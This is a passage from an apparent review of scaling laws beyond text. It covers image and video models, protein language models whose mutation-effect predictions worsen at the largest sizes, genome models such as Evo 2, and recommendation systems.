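| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.13 | 2.20 | 26% | 1.7% |
| Video | 0.24 | 1.01 | 42% | 5.5% |
| Mathematics | 0.16 | 0.28 | 31% | 14% |

The smallest images and the video have the same scaling exponent, but the total gain for video is about 12 times as large. On 8 × 8 images, a model with 100 million parameters is within about 1% of the irreducible loss, so a larger model can improve very little.

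Henighan and colleagues interpret the floor as the randomness in the data and the rest of the loss as the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. This is correct only if an unlimited transformer with unlimited data would learn the true probabilities. In the mathematics problems, each answer follows from its question, so the randomness is zero and, on this interpretation, the floor should be too. But the fitted floor was 0.28 when the team varied model size and 0.14 when they varied computation. A fitted floor can therefore include errors that a particular design and training method fail to remove.

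The team tracked the loss on a thousand individual test images, and for almost every image it fell smoothly as model size increased, unlike the three time series on which Yao and colleagues saw sudden drops. The effect of earlier context varied more between kinds of data. In video, as in text, loss fell as a power law with the amount of earlier context. In images it did not, and the pixels near the center were among the hardest to predict.

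Later studies have mostly kept the formula but changed the advice on how to divide computation between model size and training data. Henighan's team estimated that with ten times the computation, the best model would be about five times as large, whatever the type of data. Newer studies of text, weather maps and driving recommend devoting a larger share to training data. Henighan's team had already noticed that its trends for data and computation would eventually contradict each other, so at least one of them had to fail.

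Henighan's team also tested whether a lower loss made the models more useful. They fine-tuned the 32 × 32 image models to classify pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. The error rate kept falling as a power of model size, even above 10 million parameters, where the loss on predicting pixels was already close to its floor. Networks of the same sizes trained only on the labeled pictures overfitted. The last few percent of the loss apparently reflected much of what a model needs to know to recognize objects. Small gains from enlarging a forecasting model might likewise matter more for some uses than the average error suggests, though this isn't guaranteed.

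### Protein models that predict sequences better and mutations worse

A protein is a chain of amino acids of 20 standard kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. Many protein language models learn by filling in hidden letters in known sequences. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) reports that their loss closely follows a power law and that even heavily trained models seem undertrained. It concludes that further scaling could improve these models substantially.

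One of the main uses of these models is to predict which mutations damage a protein. Laboratories measure this by making thousands of versions of a protein, usually with one amino acid changed in each, and testing how well they work. The ProteinGym benchmark collects 217 such experiments. A model predicts the results without training on them. Researchers divide the probability it gives to the new amino acid by the probability it gives to the original at the same position, and use the logarithm of this ratio as the mutation's score. They then calculate the Spearman correlation between the scores and the measurements, which is 1 if both rank the mutations in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

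The largest models are not the best at predicting mutation effects. In *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 487,000 mutations from 154 of the experiments, focusing on ESM2, a family of six models with 8 million to 15 billion parameters. Larger versions gave the natural proteins higher probability, as expected from their lower training loss. But the 650-million-parameter version predicted mutation effects better than the 3-billion and 15-billion versions.

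Two other families show the same pattern. xTrimoPGLM does better with 3 billion parameters than with 10 billion or 100 billion, and ProGen3 does better with 1 billion or 3 billion than with 10 billion or 46 billion. *Efficient inference, training, and fine-tuning of protein language models* also found that ESM models perform best at 650 million parameters, in a test on 94 human proteins. That test also used ProteinGym data, so it confirms the calculation more than it extends the finding.

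One example is PTEN, a protein that helps prevent tumors. Predictions from the 150-million-parameter version of ESM2 had a correlation of 0.55 with the measured effects of PTEN mutations on cell growth, and 0.46 with their effects on the protein's stability. The 15-billion-parameter version scored below 0.3 on both, even though it is better at the task it was trained on. The 8-million-parameter version also scored below 0.3 on both. Hou and colleagues chose PTEN as an illustration, and when they average over all the experiments, the correlation peaks at a larger model size.

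### Why greater confidence can hurt

Hou and colleagues' explanation is that large models assign too high a probability to the original sequence. In an invented example, a protein has one position that tolerates changes and another that is vital. A medium-sized model gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.15 at the tolerant position and 0.90 at the vital one, and divides the rest equally among the other 19 amino acids. A mutation then scores −1.2 at the tolerant position and −5.1 at the vital one, so the model separates the two clearly.

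A much larger model might give the original amino acids probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99, which makes the scores −6.8 and −7.5. The model now treats both positions as vital, and a change of one percentage point in its confidence could reverse the order of the scores. This matters because the correlation depends only on their order, not on how negative they are. A very small model has the opposite problem, because it gives every amino acid a similar probability, so all its scores are close to zero.

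Findings from protein models support this account. Many kinds of model predicted best when they gave the original amino acids a typical probability of about 0.3, and did worse when they were much more or much less confident. ESM2 models of all sizes performed about equally well on proteins whose typical probability was near 0.3. The 650-million-parameter version did best overall because more proteins fell in that range than with the other sizes.

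The team also split the task into two parts. At high confidence, the models got worse at predicting which positions are sensitive to change, but kept getting better at predicting which replacements are worst at a given position. All the models were much weaker at the second part, with average correlations below 0.3, so improvement there could not make up for the loss on the first.

A model's confidence also depends partly on chance. Five versions of an older model, ESM1v, differ only in their random seeds, yet for one mouse protein the typical probability of the original amino acid was about 0.33 in one version and 0.10 in another. Gordon, Lu and Abbeel had already found that the probability a model gives a protein indicates how well it will predict the effects of that protein's mutations (*Protein Language Model Fitness is a Matter of Preference*).

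This evidence is still mostly correlational. Hou and colleagues compared existing models and did not train a large one while limiting its confidence, which would be a more direct test. But their account does explain why larger models predict mutations in viral proteins better, an apparent exception. Viruses are rare in the training data, so even the largest models are not yet too confident about them.

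Forecasting models should be less prone to this problem because they learn to predict the future values their users want, whereas protein models learn to predict which sequences exist in nature, and researchers then use those probabilities to estimate how well a mutated protein works. The risk for forecasting models is greater when people use their output for something else, such as detecting faults or choosing how much stock to order.

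### Attempts to restore the gain

Earlier protein models may have had too little data. *ProteomeLM* describes a clear case, with models trained on 160 million proteins grouped by organism. Loss improved steadily as the models grew from 5.6 million to 112 million parameters, but a model with 328 million did no better and sometimes did worse. Changing the largest model's number of layers and their width made little difference early in training. The paper attributes the lack of improvement to overfitting, which also held back the largest weather models.

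Biohub, a research organization, trained newer models on far more sequences. Its *ESM Cambrian* reports on versions with 300 million, 600 million and 6 billion parameters, each of which processed 6.2 trillion tokens. It measures how accurately each model predicts contacts, pairs of amino acids that are far apart in the chain but touch in the folded protein. Accuracy rose along a straight line as computation grew, and small experiments predicted the large models' results. The 600-million-parameter model also rivaled the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM2, so better data and training had about the same effect as a fivefold increase in size.

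In *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, a talk on this work, Yoo attributes ESM2's earlier plateau in contact prediction to the size of its training set, about 50 million sequences. The new collection is about 56 times as large. That explanation is plausible, but Biohub also changed the network design and the length of training. More importantly, predicting contacts is a different task from ranking mutations. Hou and colleagues accept that model size helps with protein structure, so a better contact score is not evidence against their objection.

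*Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) varied only the training data. It compared models trained on yearly snapshots of a public protein database from 2011 to 2024, and scored them on ProteinGym. *Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data*, another version of the study, reports that accuracy improved with later snapshots, but not steadily. It found no clear scaling law and inferred that the data had not yet run out. That inference is weak, because an irregular curve could also mean that most new sequences add little information relevant to mutations.

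Training on measured mutations is a more promising remedy. Profluent trained its ProGen3 models at sizes up to 46 billion parameters, and *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* describes how the company used scaling laws to balance size and data. The largest versions do worse at predicting the effects of mutations without further training, but Hou and colleagues note that larger models tend to do better after fine-tuning on laboratory measurements. This suggests that the larger models contain useful information that the usual score doesn't capture, much as fine-tuning revealed the benefit of size in the image models. Profluent's *Introducing ProGen3* also reports that larger versions generate a wider variety of proteins, which is useful for designing new ones.

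Another option is to give the model related proteins directly. Hou and colleagues tested a method that counts how often each amino acid occurs at each position in a protein's relatives. It reached an average correlation of 0.36 without a neural network. Models trained on one protein family at a time did not become less accurate at high confidence. The team therefore recommends comparing a large model's probabilities with those from relatives before relying on its predictions.

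Some weaknesses remain at every size. *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling* (2026) swapped the letters that stand for amino acids. The swap does not affect a method that relies only on patterns among related sequences, because those patterns remain. But after a random swap, ESM2's overlap score stayed near zero, at 0.042 with 8 million parameters and 0.035 with 3 billion. This suggests that larger versions rely on familiar amino acids as heavily as small ones do, though it is not a practical failure, since no real protein has scrambled labels.

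Extra depth also helps less than expected. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) measured ProteinGym accuracy after each layer and found that the final layers of the largest ESM2 models added little. Qiu and colleagues found something similar in large forecasters, although the protein models had far more data.

### Genome models

DNA has four letters, but a genome can contain billions of them, and long stretches have no known function. Evo 2 is one of the largest models of DNA, with 40 billion parameters in its largest version and 9.3 trillion training tokens. Most published evidence on model size comes from comparing finished models such as Evo 2, which also differ in design and data.

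Evo 2's scale helps on some tasks but not others. *RAGenome* (2026) compares several models on predicting the effects of DNA variants. The score is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen variant with an effect above a randomly chosen variant without one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Approach | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPN-Star | Compares the same stretch of DNA across species | 0.92 |
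| GPN-MSA | Compares the same stretch of DNA across species | 0.90 |
| RAGenome | Retrieves related sequences | 0.87 |
| Evo 2 | Large general model | 0.80 |
| NT-MS | General model with 2.5 billion parameters, trained on over 850 species | 0.57 |

The best models here have direct access to the most important evidence, which is whether a DNA letter has stayed the same in many species for millions of years. Changing such a letter is probably harmful. A general model has to learn this indirectly. But on finding genes, Evo 2 led in most categories, and the two GPN models did poorly because they read only short stretches at a time. *RAGenome* attributes Evo 2's lead to its larger model size, dataset and computing budget, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

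A smaller general model can also come close to Evo 2. *Beyond Conditional Computation* (2026) describes Gengram-10B, which uses 2.87 billion parameters at a time and trained on 200 billion tokens, about one forty-sixth as many as Evo 2. It matched or beat much larger models on several tasks, including recognizing the parts of genes that cells keep when they make proteins. These results support the model's design, which adds a retrieval step, but provide little evidence of how a larger version would perform.

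*GENEB* (2026) compared 40 genome models. Among the 36 with suitable training data, it found 25 pairs in which one model beat another at least five times its size. Size is therefore an unreliable guide for choosing a model, but we can't conclude that larger models are usually worse without knowing how many pairs with that large a size gap the larger model won.

In *GENEB*, MutBERT, with 86 million parameters, scored 0.529, while a version of the original Evo with 7 billion scored 0.298. This is the paper's most striking result but the least informative about size, because Evo had trained only on microbes such as bacteria, whose cells have no nucleus, and 12 of the benchmark's 13 categories concern organisms whose cells have one. *GENEB* attributes such results to this kind of data mismatch.

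### Models that predict what users do next

A recommendation system can treat a person's clicks, views and purchases as a sequence and predict the next action. Meta's 2024 HSTU model drew wide attention to scaling laws in this field. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) calls HSTU groundbreaking and credits it with showing that the scaling law for language models also applies to recommendation. Meta's evidence at the largest scale comes from its own users' data, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment.

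*Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (2026) disputes that the question is settled, arguing that nobody had yet established a predictable scaling law for recommendation models. It attributes this to the raw logs of user behavior and suggests that even an advanced model design would struggle to scale predictably on them. It proposes training language models on carefully constructed synthetic data instead. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a law, since smooth improvement in one model family on one company's data is weaker evidence than a formula that predicts results elsewhere.

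Other researchers tested the idea in a competition run by the Chinese technology company Tencent. *OnePiece* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two common designs within one network. One compresses a user's history into a vector and looks for items with similar vectors, while the other generates a code for the next item piece by piece. The loss of both followed a power law, and the fitted curve explained over 90% of the variation, though gains can be leveling off even when the fit is that close.

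Cao and colleagues also raise the more basic problem that a recommender has no single correct next item. A person who bought a tent might have been just as happy with a different one, or might never have seen the best option. The logs record responses to the items the existing system showed. A larger model could therefore reduce its loss by predicting more accurately what that system would show, without recommending anything better.

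The total error may also combine different kinds of learning. *Understanding Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs from a Model-scaling View* (2025) proposes a formula that treats what a model learns from users' histories separately from what it learns about the items, such as their descriptions and pictures. Each part has its own parameter count, and the amount of data stays fixed. Under such a formula, adding parameters could improve one part while the other still limits the overall result.

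*Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026), an industry case study of a working system, found scaling "useful but uneven". The same model served several purposes, including finding candidate items and scoring new ones, and performance on these improved at different rates toward different apparent ceilings. Its developers therefore fitted a separate curve with a floor for each task and used the curves to decide where a larger model was still worthwhile. They also had to retrain the model repeatedly as tastes and catalogs changed, so each increase in size added a recurring cost. Like Meta's results, these come from a company's own system, and an outside team would need comparable user data to check the ceilings.
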